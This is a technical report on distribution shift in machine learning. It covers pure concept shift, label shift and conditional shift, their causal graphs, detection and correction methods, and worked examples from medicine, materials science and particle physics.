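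Any procedure for choosing a rule has the same data in A as in B, so it is equally likely to choose a given rule in either. For any rule h and input x, the probabilities that h(x) is correct in A and in B add up to 1. Both towns have the same P(X), so the overall accuracies of h also add up to 1. For example, the source rule is right in 88% of cases in A and 12% in B. So no rule can do better in both towns than tossing a coin, which is right in half of cases.

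The same reasoning rules out detecting the shift from inputs alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that any monitoring statistic that uses only the inputs is a function of X, so its distribution cannot change while P(X) stays the same. This applies to a model's confidence, the share of cases it marks as positive and the disagreement between two models, since all of these depend only on the input. An alarm that relies on unlabelled data will therefore go off no more often after a pure concept shift than without one. The paper also reports a test in which pure concept shift produced exactly zero change in every measure, a result that was almost certain because the measures don't depend on the labels.

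Unlabelled data also cannot show how much accuracy has fallen. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who knows the full source distribution and the target P(X) can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines the target P(Y|X). Estimating the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor. The paper's estimator sets a confidence threshold on source data and counts the target inputs that exceed it. On image and text benchmarks, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But if P(X) is unchanged, the count is too, so the estimator would miss the fall from 88% to 80% in the town with the filter.

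### Labels, more domains and bounded changes

The argument assumes that the target domain provides no labels, but in simple cases a few are enough to choose the right rule. In the town with the filter, the choice between the two rules depends on whether most well drinkers fall ill. If we find out whether 25 of them fell ill, the majority outcome will identify the right rule about 96% of the time. Finding 25 well drinkers by random sampling would require following up about 100 residents. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that many drift detectors need a label for every example, which is unrealistic when data arrive quickly. Others need labels only for a chosen subset, but their criteria for choosing it can stop working when the data or the model changes.

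In many applications the labels arrive anyway, but later. Gama and colleagues describe a loop in which a model predicts, receives the true label after some time and updates itself. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) adds that if feedback arrives at every step, one can model the drift and predict the next change.

Even with labels, monitoring the error rate is not always enough to detect concept shift. If half of the well drinkers in the target town fell ill and nobody else did, the source rule would still be right in 88% of cases, even though P(Y|X) would have changed for both groups. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, warn that a model's loss is only loosely connected to changes in P(Y|X), and that the connection depends heavily on the kind of model.

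Another premise is that the source data contain no information about how P(Y|X) varies between domains, which is true of a single source domain, but several labelled ones may show a pattern. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) considers several source hospitals with labelled data and a target hospital with only unlabelled data. It assumes that an unobserved variable causes any differences in the joint distribution between hospitals, and gives conditions under which the best predictor for the target hospital can be recovered. Those conditions have to connect the change in P(Y|X) to something visible in the unlabelled data. More source towns would not help distinguish A from B if A and B still had identical unlabelled data.

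The argument also allows P(Y|X) to change by any amount, even to reverse. Suppose instead we know that P(Y=1|X=x) differs by at most 0.1 between the towns for each x. Then between 57% and 77% of well drinkers in the target town fall ill, and Y=X is still the best rule, right in at least 78% of cases. Any bound below 1/6 guarantees that the rule stays the best, because 2/3 is 1/6 above one half. Butler and colleagues make the same point qualitatively when they say that many strategies work well under a weak shift because the model had little adapting to do. But the bound has to be justified by something other than unlabelled target data.

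Last, the argument needs P(X) to stay the same. In practice P(X) and P(Y|X) very often change together, according to *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), which gives the example of satellite images from different places and times. Detectors that work without labels depend on the two changing together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) acknowledges that such detectors can find a change in P(Y|X) only when P(X) changes as well. Even then, an alarm doesn't show that P(Y|X) has changed, because the detector would also raise it if more people in a town drank from an equally dangerous well.

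### Redefined sepsis and recalculated band gaps

The clearest real cases of pure concept shift come from changes in how people assign labels. Sepsis-3, published in 2016, replaced the Sepsis-2 definition of sepsis. Butler and colleagues describe the change as a move from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction. An infected patient with strong signs of inflammation but no organ dysfunction could count as a case under the old definition but not under the new one. A model trained on the old labels would still flag such patients, and would be wrong under the new definition even if the patients had not changed. Webb and colleagues mention tax law, where an amendment can change which taxpayers count as compliant.

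The graph D→Y←X fits sepsis because Y is the recorded label, which clinicians assign by applying a definition to the readings, and D indicates which definition they use. If Y were the disease itself, the arrow would run from Y to X, because the disease causes the abnormal readings. The shift is pure if similar patients arrive and staff take the same measurements. It would stop being pure if the new criteria led doctors to order more tests of organ function, since the inputs would then change as well.

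The new definition is public, which gives hospitals an advantage that the undetectability argument omits. If the old records include the measurements the definition requires, a hospital can relabel its past patients and retrain the model without waiting for new cases. This isn't always possible. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no code in the International Classification of Diseases until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. If a patient's record contains no test for the virus, the hospital may be unable to tell afterwards whether the patient had COVID-19.

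In materials science, the inputs can be identical by construction. *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of models for three-dimensional scientific data, uses a dataset of more than 20,000 materials, mostly metal-organic frameworks, which are crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. The label is the band gap, the energy that an electron needs before it can conduct electricity through the material. Four approximate quantum-mechanical methods, PBE, HLE17, HSE06* and HSE06, give values for the same materials. PBE takes little computation and tends to underestimate the band gap. The average value rises with each method in that order, and HSE06, which is the most accurate and takes the most computation, gives much higher values than the rest.

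If D is the method of calculation, it affects only Y. Since the materials are the same, more unlabelled ones would give no information about how HSE06 differs from PBE. The only exact way to relabel a material is to run the more computationally demanding calculation, but relabelling a small number can help. With HSE06 as the target, retraining on 100 labelled materials cut the average prediction error by about a third.

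Both cases are unusually clear examples of concept shift because people can apply a new labelling procedure to the same inputs, which keeps P(X) fixed. When the world changes instead of the labelling, it is harder to be sure that the inputs stayed the same. For example, more people might drink from the well because it now has a filter.

### Conflicting names

Much of the research on changes in P(Y|X) concerns data streams, in which examples arrive one after another and their distribution may change over time. Researchers there use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y). Gama and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) real drift, whether or not P(X) also changes, and a change in P(X) alone virtual drift. Time plays the role of D in the graphs. Hinder and colleagues show that a distribution drifts exactly when the data and time are dependent. Real drift is then a dependence between Y and time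 given X, although Hinder and colleagues write "independence", which is the condition for no real drift.

Other authors define the same terms differently. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in P(X|Y), and virtual drift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Gama and colleagues would call the earlier covariate shift, in which the share of well drinkers rises to 0.6, virtual drift. But that shift also raises the share of ill people who drank from the well from 80% to 95%, which changes P(X|Y), so it is real drift by the 2022 definition. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) reserves "real concept drift" for cases where P(X) is fixed. Hinder and colleagues report that some authors use "concept shift" for a sudden change and "concept drift" for a gradual one.

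"Conditional shift" is ambiguous because P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) are both conditional distributions. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives it as another name for concept shift, while Zou and colleagues use it for a change in P(X|Y) when P(Y) stays the same. This report uses the second meaning because a change in P(Y|X) is already called "concept shift" and a change in P(X|Y) also needs a name.

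Papers disagree more substantially over spurious correlations. In *GOOD*, a benchmark for data in the form of networks, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) invariant, but they produce it by changing a spurious correlation. In one dataset they colour handwritten digits so that each colour usually goes with a particular digit, then change the pairing in the test data. They acknowledge that this inevitably changes P(X). They also assume that part of the input, here the digit's shape, fully determines the label. If so, P(Y|X) does not change for a model that uses the whole image, because the image includes the shape, and only P(Y|colour) changes. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) uses "concept drift" for a similar construction with two sets of Amazon reviews. In the source domain, 80% of one set and 20% of the other are positive, and in the target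 domain, half of each set is positive.

Here, concept shift means any change in P(Y|X), because the model learns P(Y|X) and a change in it can make predictions wrong whether or not P(X) changes. Concept shift is "pure" when P(X) stays the same, following the "pure class drift" of Webb and colleagues, and the undetectability argument applies only to that case. A changed spurious correlation has a separate name because it may or may not change P(Y|X) and has a different remedy. If the correlation between a digit's colour and its label changes, a model can ignore colour and rely on shape, but ignoring some of a patient's readings would not turn Sepsis-2 labels into Sepsis-3 labels.

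| What changes | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y\|X), with or without P(X) | Concept shift | Real drift (Gama and colleagues); class drift (Webb and colleagues); distributional shift (Barboza and colleagues) |
| P(Y\|X), with P(X) invariant | Pure concept shift | Pure class drift (Webb and colleagues); concept shift (Butler and colleagues; Gui and colleagues) |
| P(X), with P(Y\|X) invariant | Covariate shift | Virtual drift (Gama and colleagues) |
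| P(X\|Y), with P(Y) invariant | Conditional shift | Anti-causal features shift (Butler and colleagues) |

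## Label shift and conditional shift: when the label causes the input

In anticausal prediction, the label Y causes the input X, as when we predict infection from fever. The mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X|Y), and either can change between domains. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when an infection spreads but its symptoms stay the same. Conditional shift is a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays the same, as when a second illness starts causing fever in people without the infection.

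The model has to learn P(Y|X), which depends on both P(Y) and P(X|Y). Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with X = Y + N, where the label Y and the noise N are independent and uniformly distributed. Suppose Y ranges from 0 to 1 and N from 0 to 0.2. The expected input for a given label is Y + 0.1, whatever the distribution of Y. An input of 1.1, however, must have come from a label between 0.9 and 1, so the best guess for the label is 0.95. If labels in the target domain range from 0 to 2, the same input could have come from any label between 0.9 and 1.1, and the best guess is 1. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend estimating P(X|Y) first and then computing P(Y|X) with Bayes' rule.

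### What unlabelled inputs reveal about their cause

The dependence of P(Y|X) on both mechanisms can also help in semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same domain. If X causes Y, the independence of mechanisms implies that more unlabelled inputs should not help. If Y causes X, P(X) may contain information about P(Y|X). For example, if body temperatures form two clusters, around 37°C and 39°C, the unlabelled readings suggest where to divide the infected from the rest. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) claims only that such learning is possible in principle in the anticausal direction.

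Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against other researchers' published results. Of 31 regression datasets, they judged seven to be anticausal (the label causes some of the inputs) and nine to be causal (the inputs cause the label). Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give with seven datasets). The causal datasets showed little improvement (p = 0.65), but nine datasets are too few to show that the effect is absent. They sorted the datasets before analysing the results, though they describe similar sorting of the classification datasets as subjective. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language tasks.

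### The two graphs

The graph for label shift is D→Y→X. If we assign D a distribution, as before, the graph implies

P(D,X,Y) = P(D) P(Y|D) P(X|Y).

Dividing by P(D,Y) = P(D) P(Y|D) gives P(X|Y,D) = P(X|Y). Y blocks the only path from D to X, so X is independent of D given Y. Among people with the same infection status, the probability of a fever is the same in every town.

The graph for conditional shift is Y→X←D, which implies

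P(D,X,Y) = P(D) P(Y) P(X|Y,D).

Summing over X leaves P(D) P(Y), so Y is independent of D and the infection is equally common in both towns.

Neither graph makes Y independent of D given X. In label shift, the path from D to Y is a direct arrow. In conditional shift, X is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path. Writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows how P(Y|X) changes:

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)].

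The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the input x favours infection. The second is the odds of infection before we see the input. Label shift changes only the second factor, so it multiplies the odds of infection given x by the same number for every x. P(Y|x) then stays the same only where it is 0 or 1, which means the input determines the label. Conditional shift changes only the likelihood ratio, so P(Y|x) stays the same only for inputs whose probability changes by the same factor in the infected and uninfected groups.

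### An epidemic and a second illness

In the source town, 20% of people have the infection. A fever occurs in 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people. Under label shift, the infection spreads to half of the target town. Under conditional shift, the infection rate stays at 20%, but a second illness raises the share of uninfected people with a fever to 40%.

| | Source | Label shift | Conditional shift |
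|---|---|---|---|
| X=1, Y=1 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| X=1, Y=0 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| X=0, Y=0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1) | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.333 |
| P(Y=1\|X=0) | 0.053 | 0.182 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy of Y=X | 88% | 85% | 64% |
| Accuracy of always predicting Y=0 | 80% | 50% | 80% |

The epidemic raises the odds of infection from 1/4 to 1, a factor of four. For people with a fever, the odds rise from 2 to 8, so their probability of infection is now 0.889. Accuracy falls by only three points. Y=X is still the best rule, as it is for any infection rate between 1/9 and 9/11, because a person with a fever is then more likely to be infected than not, and a person without a fever is less likely to be infected than not.

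A model from the source town would get the probabilities wrong, however. It would still assign people with a fever a 67% chance of infection, when the true figure is 89%. A doctor who relied on the model and treated only people whose chance was above 80% would therefore leave all of them untreated.

The second illness harms the rule's performance more. The likelihood ratio for fever falls from 8 to 2, and only a third of people with a fever now have the infection. The source rule is right 64% of the time, while predicting that nobody is infected is right 80% of the time, the best any rule based on fever alone can do.

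### Correcting label shift without target labels

If we knew the infection rate in the target town, we could correct for label shift by multiplying the model's odds by four. Usually we know only how many people there have a fever, but under label shift this is enough to find the infection rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) solves for P_T(Y) using any classifier and its confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true label.

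Call the classifier's prediction ŷ. It depends on the label only through the input, so if P(X|Y) is invariant, P(ŷ|Y) is invariant too. The rule Y=X flags 80% of infected people and 10% of others in the source town, and under label shift it does the same in the target town. If it flags 45% of the target town and the unknown infection rate is q, then

0.45 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.5. With more than two labels, there is one equation for each possible prediction i:

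P_T(ŷ=i) = Σ_j P_S(ŷ=i, Y=j) w(j), where w(j) = P_T(Y=j) / P_S(Y=j).

The joint probabilities come from labelled source data that the classifier did not train on, and the left side comes from running the classifier on target inputs. Solving the equations gives a weight for each label, which in the example is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for infected people and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for uninfected people. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier on the source examples with these weights. They set any negative estimate to zero, because training with a negative weight would push the classifier towards errors. As described earlier, weights have little effect on a large network that fits every training example. Multiplying the odds after training avoids this problem, but it needs accurate probabilities in the source domain.

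The share of positive predictions can be a poor estimate of the infection rate. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients in August, which is also the true rate, and 5% in January. They suspect the true January rate is above 5%, and it can be estimated from the confusion matrix. If the August model misses half of the real cases and half of its alarms are false, its sensitivity is 50% and its false-positive rate is about 0.05%. Solving the equation for January gives a pneumonia rate of 9.9%, nearly twice the share of patients the model flags.

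The method requires that P(X|Y) be invariant, that every label in the target domain also occur in the source, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two labels, the matrix is invertible as long as the classifier flags infected and uninfected people at different rates, even if it is inaccurate and its probabilities are wrong. Schölkopf and colleagues had stated the underlying requirement in 2012, which is that different distributions of the label must produce different distributions of the input.

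A weak classifier still makes the estimate noisier. In the example, q = (P_T(ŷ=1) − 0.1)/0.7. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of the share flagged is about 1.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 raises it to 2.2. If the classifier flagged 55% of infected people and 45% of the rest, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 16 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove similarly divides by the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The bound also grows with the size of the weights, so they recommend equal numbers of each label in the training data when the developer can choose.

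Detecting a change in P(Y) is simpler than estimating it. When the three conditions hold, P(Y) has changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has, so a test can compare one predicted label per image instead of thousands of pixels. When Lipton and colleagues removed half of the images of the digit 5 from the source part of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, comparing predictions detected the change more often than a standard test on the images themselves. They advise correcting the classifier only after such a test has found a shift, since an unnecessary correction can make it worse.

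Their experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, show good estimates and improved accuracy, but they created every shift by resampling the labels. This keeps P(X|Y) fixed, whereas a real epidemic may change it. For example, if people go to the clinic earlier during an epidemic, their symptoms will be milder. In Butler and colleagues' screening example, earlier diagnosis similarly changed how much weight lung cancer patients had lost.

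Lipton and colleagues propose checking for label shift by applying the estimated weights to the source inputs and testing whether the reweighted inputs have the same distribution as the target inputs. A mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a match is only weaker evidence for it, because some conditional shifts also produce a match.

### Why conditional shift has no unique solution

In the town with the second illness, 48% of people have a fever. An analyst who assumed label shift would solve 0.48 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) and conclude that 54% of the town has the infection and that 90% of people with a fever are infected. The true figures are 20% and 33%. The check on the inputs would not reveal the error, because an infection rate of 54% with the old symptoms would also give 48% of people a fever.

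Knowing that the shift is conditional, with P(Y=1) still 0.2, removes this error but doesn't determine P(X|Y). Write a for the share of infected people with a fever and b for the share of others. The only constraint from the target town is

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.48.

The single equation has two unknowns. The true values are a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, but a = 0 with b = 0.6 and a = 1 with b = 0.35 fit equally well. The probability that a person with a fever has the infection is 0.2a/0.48, so it can be anything from 0 to 42%.

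Here the analyst can still find the best rule. At most 42% of people with a fever are infected, and at most 38% of people without one, so predicting that nobody is infected is best for every possible a and b. In other cases the analyst can't determine even the best rule. If 24% of the target town had a fever, as in the source, then a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 would be possible, and the best rule would be Y=X. But a = 0.2 and b = 0.25 would also be possible, and then only a sixth of people with a fever would be infected, so the best rule would be to predict that nobody is.

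Data from more unlabelled patients would only make the estimate of the 48% or the 24% more precise. Richer inputs don't remove the difficulty either, because they add unknowns to P(X|Y) along with constraints. For this reason, *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* calls conditional shift ill-posed in general.

### Location-scale changes and other restrictions

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) defines target shift, another name for label shift, as a change in P(Y) alone, and conditional shift as a change in P(X|Y) "with certain constraints". When P(Y) changes too, the term is generalised target shift. The graph for generalised target shift has arrows from D to Y, from D to X and from Y to X, so it guarantees no invariance. Recovering anything therefore depends on the constraints on how P(X|Y) changes.

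The restriction is that each class may only move and stretch. For every label y, the target inputs have the distribution of

a(y) X + b(y),

where X follows the source distribution for that label, a(y) is the change of scale and b(y) the change of location. The sepsis model at the start of this report could be a simple case. If the second hospital's monitors read 2% high with a constant offset, a and b are the same for septic and non-septic patients, and undoing the transformation is just calibration. The method looks for values that, together with weights for the labels, make the transformed source inputs match the unlabelled target inputs.

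With a continuous input, the target domain provides far more than one equation. Suppose temperatures in the source town are normally distributed, around 39°C for the infected 20% and 37°C for everyone else, and the target town's readings form two normally distributed groups, 20% around 39.5°C and 80% around 37.5°C. A mixture of two different normal distributions can be separated into its components in only one way, so the unlabelled readings determine both groups. If P(Y=1) is still 0.2, the smaller group must be the infected one, and the target town's thermometers evidently read half a degree high.

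If P(Y) may also have changed, a second explanation fits. Perhaps 80% of the town is infected, and readings have dropped to 37.5°C for the infected and risen to 39.5°C for the uninfected. This is medically absurd, but it satisfies the restriction, because moving and stretching can turn any normal distribution into any other. We can rule it out only if we have background knowledge, such as that infected people run hotter, or if the classes have distributions with different shapes. The literature describes location-scale changes as identifiable in general, but the exceptions matter in simple models.

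Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, report that the location-scale method had worked much better than the alternatives for classifying satellite images. They still think its restriction may be too strong, so they replace it with the assumption that, for each label, the target distribution of inputs is a mixture of the distributions for that label in several labelled source domains. If the sources are aerial photographs of forests and fields, some sets taken in dry conditions and others in wet ones, a target area that is partly dry and partly wet would satisfy the assumption, but a snow-covered one would not. They fit the mixture weights and the label proportions by matching the target inputs, and prove that a perfect match recovers the whole target distribution if certain combinations of the source distributions are linearly independent. They consider this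 condition normal for continuous inputs, but it fails for an input with only two values, such as the presence or absence of fever, because three or more distributions over two values are always linearly dependent.

Later restrictions concern only part of the input. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) looks for components of the input whose distribution given the label is invariant after a location-scale change, and lets the other components change freely. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the domain affects only some of the hidden variables that generate the data, and only in a limited way. Under its conditions, the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the target domain is identifiable. Like the location-scale assumption, these are assumptions about how the world changes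 between domains, which the unlabelled data can contradict but not prove.

In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) studies another family of shifts, in which the ratio P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y) is a function of x multiplied by a function of y. Any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, an infection might spread through a town, and then people with a fever might become more likely to visit the clinic that collects the data. This family is narrower than generalised target shift, but Tasche notes that unlabelled target inputs still do not determine the two functions without further constraints.

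### Matching representations across domains

Many neural-network methods for unlabelled target domains learn a representation Z of the input instead of estimating P(Y) or P(X|Y). They train the network so that Z predicts source labels and has the same distribution in both domains. This is meant to make a classifier trained on source representations work on target ones, but matching the distributions forces errors under label shift.

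Suppose 20% of people in the source and 50% in the target have the infection, and P(Z) is the same in both domains. Any classifier that uses only Z must then flag the same share p of people in both. Its error rate is at least the difference between p and the true share of infected people, which is |p − 0.2| in the source and |p − 0.5| in the target. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.3 for every p. A classifier with no errors in the source has p = 0.2, so it is wrong about at least 30% of people in the target.

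The errors in the fever example exceed this minimum. In the source 24% of people have a fever and in the epidemic 45% do, so the only function of X with the same distribution in both is a constant, and the matched representation has to discard the fever. A classifier based on it would predict that nobody is infected and would have an error of 20% in the source and 50% in the target. The original, unadapted rule had errors of 12% and 15%.

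*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general version for any representation and any classifier built on it:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))².

The left side is the sum of the two error rates. On the right, d(Y) is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions in the two domains, which is zero when they are equal, and d(Z) is the same distance for the representation. The bound applies when d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z). Training that pushes d(Z) towards zero therefore raises the minimum error whenever the label proportions differ. For label proportions of 20% and 50%, the bound is below 4% when d(Z) is zero, much weaker than the 30% from counting predictions. The paper acknowledges that its bound is not always the tightest.

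Matching can fail even when the label proportions are equal. The same paper gives an example in which both d(Y) and d(Z) are zero and the two error rates still add up to 1, so a classifier that is perfect in the source is wrong about every target example. The representation has aligned each class in one domain with the opposite class in the other, and matching P(Z) can't prevent this because P(Z) doesn't include the labels.

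The effect also appears in training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the 2019 paper's experiments on three digit datasets, two of handwritten digits and one of photographed house numbers. Target accuracy rose quickly and then fell while source accuracy kept improving, and the fall was more apparent when the label proportions differed more between source and target. A developer without target labels would see only the improvement in source accuracy.

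*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms that match P(Z), the distribution of a representation Z, across domains are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. It proposes matching P(Z|Y) instead. The paper calls its assumption that some representation has the same P(Z|Y) across domains generalised label shift. This is narrower than the similarly named generalised target shift because it requires such a representation to exist. If one does, label shift holds for Z, and the confusion matrix can again be used to estimate the label proportions. But checking that P(Z|Y) matches would require target labels, so the method has the same identification problem as conditional shift.

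### Changes in the background and changes in the signal

Conditional shift covers changes with very different consequences, depending on which part of the input they affect. Zou and colleagues split X into a causal part Xc and an independent part Xi, where Xi carries no information about Y once Xc is known. The name "causal part" can mislead here, since Xc is an effect of the label. The split gives

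P(X|Y) = P(Xc|Y) P(Xi|Xc),

because P(Xi|Xc,Y) reduces to P(Xi|Xc). If P(Y) is fixed and only one factor changes, there are two subtypes. In one, D points into Xi and changes only P(Xi|Xc). In the other, D points into Xc and changes only P(Xc|Y).

Let Xc be a patient's temperature, and let Xi record whether the nurse measured it twice. In the source hospital, nurses repeat the measurement only when the first reading is high, so a repeat is associated with infection but gives no information about infection beyond the temperature. If nurses in the target hospital repeat every measurement, D points into Xi. A model that relies on temperature is unaffected, but one that treats a repeat as a sign of infection will raise many false alarms. If the second illness arrives instead, D points into Xc, and temperature becomes a less reliable sign of infection.

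Zou and colleagues study both subtypes in simulated particle collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider. Each collision event sends out many particles, and the input is the set of three-dimensional points where they hit the detector. The label records whether the event contains a particular decay, such as a Z boson turning into two muons. Physicists call this decay the signal. The arrow runs from Y to X because what happens in the collision determines where the hits occur. Hits from the signal particles make up Xc, and hits from everything else make up Xi.

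The first experiment increases the pileup level, which is the number of background collisions that particle beams produce around the one of interest. Zou and colleagues train models at a pileup level of 10 and test them at 50 and 90. The signal tracks stay the same, so the causal graph has an arrow from D to Xi, and in theory P(Y|X) is invariant, as in covariate shift.

In practice a model receives all the points as a single set and has to infer which ones belong to the signal. Suppose that half of all events contain the signal, and that each background collision has a 1% chance of leaving tracks that look like it. At a pileup level of 10, about 10% of events without the signal contain a lookalike, and at a level of 90, about 60% do. A model that always detects the signal but cannot tell it from a lookalike would fall from 95% to 70% accuracy, even though the signal has not changed. The invariance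 holds for a model that is given the split into Xc and Xi, which this model is not.

In the second experiment, the signal tracks curve differently in the source and target domains. A magnetic field curves the path of a charged particle, and a particle with less momentum across the field follows a tighter curve. The positive training events contain five types of decay whose tracks have large radii, which makes them easy to tell from the background. The target events contain other decays with smaller radii, including a tau particle's decay into three muons. The background stays the same, so D points into Xc. A tightly curved track indicated background in the source domain but may belong to the signal in the target domain, so here the rule from input to label has changed, as in concept shift.

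## How the kinds overlap and what tells them apart

With one arrow between X and Y and one arrow from D to either of them, four graphs are possible. Each implies a single independence, which keeps one of the distributions P(X), P(Y|X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) invariant. The other three generally change.

| Kind of shift | Graph | Independence | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | D→X→Y | Y and D given X | P(Y\|X) |
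| Pure concept shift | X→Y←D | X and D | P(X) |
| Label shift | D→Y→X | X and D given Y | P(X\|Y) |
| Conditional shift | Y→X←D | Y and D | P(Y) |

Swapping X and Y turns covariate shift into label shift, and pure concept shift into conditional shift. The two shifts in each pair differ only in which variable the model has to predict.

Knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X narrows the choice from four graphs to two. Choosing between those two also requires knowing whether D points to X or to Y. Drinking from the well causes illness in both of these cases: if the target town has more well drinkers, D points to X, and if it has a filter on the well, D points to Y. Textbooks often use the direction of causation to choose between the kinds. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes covariate shift as the natural assumption when X causes Y, and *Doubly Flexible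 Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) likewise pairs label shift with anticausal prediction.

### Finding the direction with a second domain

Within one domain, X→Y and Y→X can each produce any joint distribution, which is why the same table fitted both the well and the fever examples. A second labelled domain helps because it adds the domain variable D. If X and Y do not influence D, its arrows can only point outwards.

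If D's only arrow points into X, then P(Y|X) is invariant when X causes Y, as it was when more people drank from the well, and P(Y) is invariant when Y causes X, as it was when another illness began to cause fevers. Given the source and target tables for both cases, an analyst could still tell which pair came from which graph with the column names removed.

*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* turns this into a procedure for many variables. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables, including D, and removes an edge when its two variables are independent given some set of the others. Suppose the edges between D and X and between X and Y remain, but the edge between D and Y is removed. The procedure then draws X→Y if the set that made D and Y independent includes X, and Y→X otherwise.

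If D is linked to both X and Y, the procedure has no independence left to use, so it looks for the direction in which the two mechanisms change independently of each other. This requires several domains. For example, four towns might have the four combinations of an infection rate of 20% or 50% and a fever rate among the uninfected of 10% or 40%. In the direction Y→X, a town's infection rate gives no information about its fever rate among the uninfected. In the direction X→Y, the towns have four different values of P(X=1) (0.24, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.60), and each value comes with its own P(Y|X). P(X) and P(Y|X) therefore change together, which suggests that X→Y is the wrong direction. If the changes are dependent in both directions, the procedure merges X and Y into one node and leaves the direction undetermined.

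These inferences all assume faithfulness, meaning that no independence holds by coincidence. Suppose that in both towns the probability of infection is 0 for people with no fever, 1/2 for those with a mild fever and 1 for those with a high fever. In the source town, 60% of people have no fever, 30% a mild one and 10% a high one. In the target town, the shares are 65%, 20% and 15%. The infection rate is 25% in both towns, so P(Y) and P(Y|X) are both invariant although P(X) has changed. The data fit D→X→Y if the constant P(Y) is a coincidence, and D→X←Y if the constant P(Y|X) is a coincidence. Even without such a coincidence, selection can mislead the procedure. If patients choose a clinic by the severity of their symptoms, the procedure will wrongly draw an arrow from symptom to disease.

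### Shifts that meet two definitions

The three-level fever meets the definitions of both covariate shift and conditional shift. The definitions can overlap because each mentions only two of the four distributions, and some authors' definitions mention only one. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (Akrout, Feriani and colleagues, 2023) defines covariate shift as any change in P(X), concept shift as any change in P(Y|X), and label shift as any change in P(Y). The epidemic that raised the infection rate from 20% to 50% meets all three of these definitions. The paper also suggests that writing the joint distribution as P(X|Y)P(Y) captures a causal relationship from Y to X, but every joint distribution can be written that way, so the factorisation cannot be evidence of causal direction.

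The stricter definitions used here still overlap. The epidemic changes P(Y|X), so it is a concept shift in the broad sense as well as a label shift. A shift can also be both a pure concept shift and a conditional shift. Suppose that 24% of people still have X=1 and 20% still have Y=1, but the share with both falls from 16% to 10%. This is a pure concept shift because P(X) is unchanged while P(Y=1|X=1) falls from 0.67 to 0.42. It is also a conditional shift because P(Y) is unchanged while P(X=1|Y=1) falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An older taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, described in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022), calls both kinds "concept shift".

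The most useful overlap concerns the two subtypes of conditional shift. Recall that Xi carries no information about Y once Xc is known. If Y causes Xc and D points only into Xi, then

P(D,Y,Xc,Xi) = P(D) P(Y) P(Xc|Y) P(Xi|Xc,D).

To find P(Y|Xc,Xi,D), we divide this by its sum over Y:

P(Y|Xc,Xi,D) = P(Y) P(Xc|Y) P(Xi|Xc,D) / Σ_y P(y) P(Xc|y) P(Xi|Xc,D).

The last factor is the only one that depends on D. It does not depend on Y, so it cancels, leaving

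P(Y|Xc,Xi,D) = P(Y) P(Xc|Y) / P(Xc) = P(Y|Xc).

So P(Y|X) stays the same while P(X) changes, which is covariate shift by definition, even though the label causes the input. The cancellation fails if Y also influences Xi directly, a case that Zou and colleagues acknowledge their split excludes.

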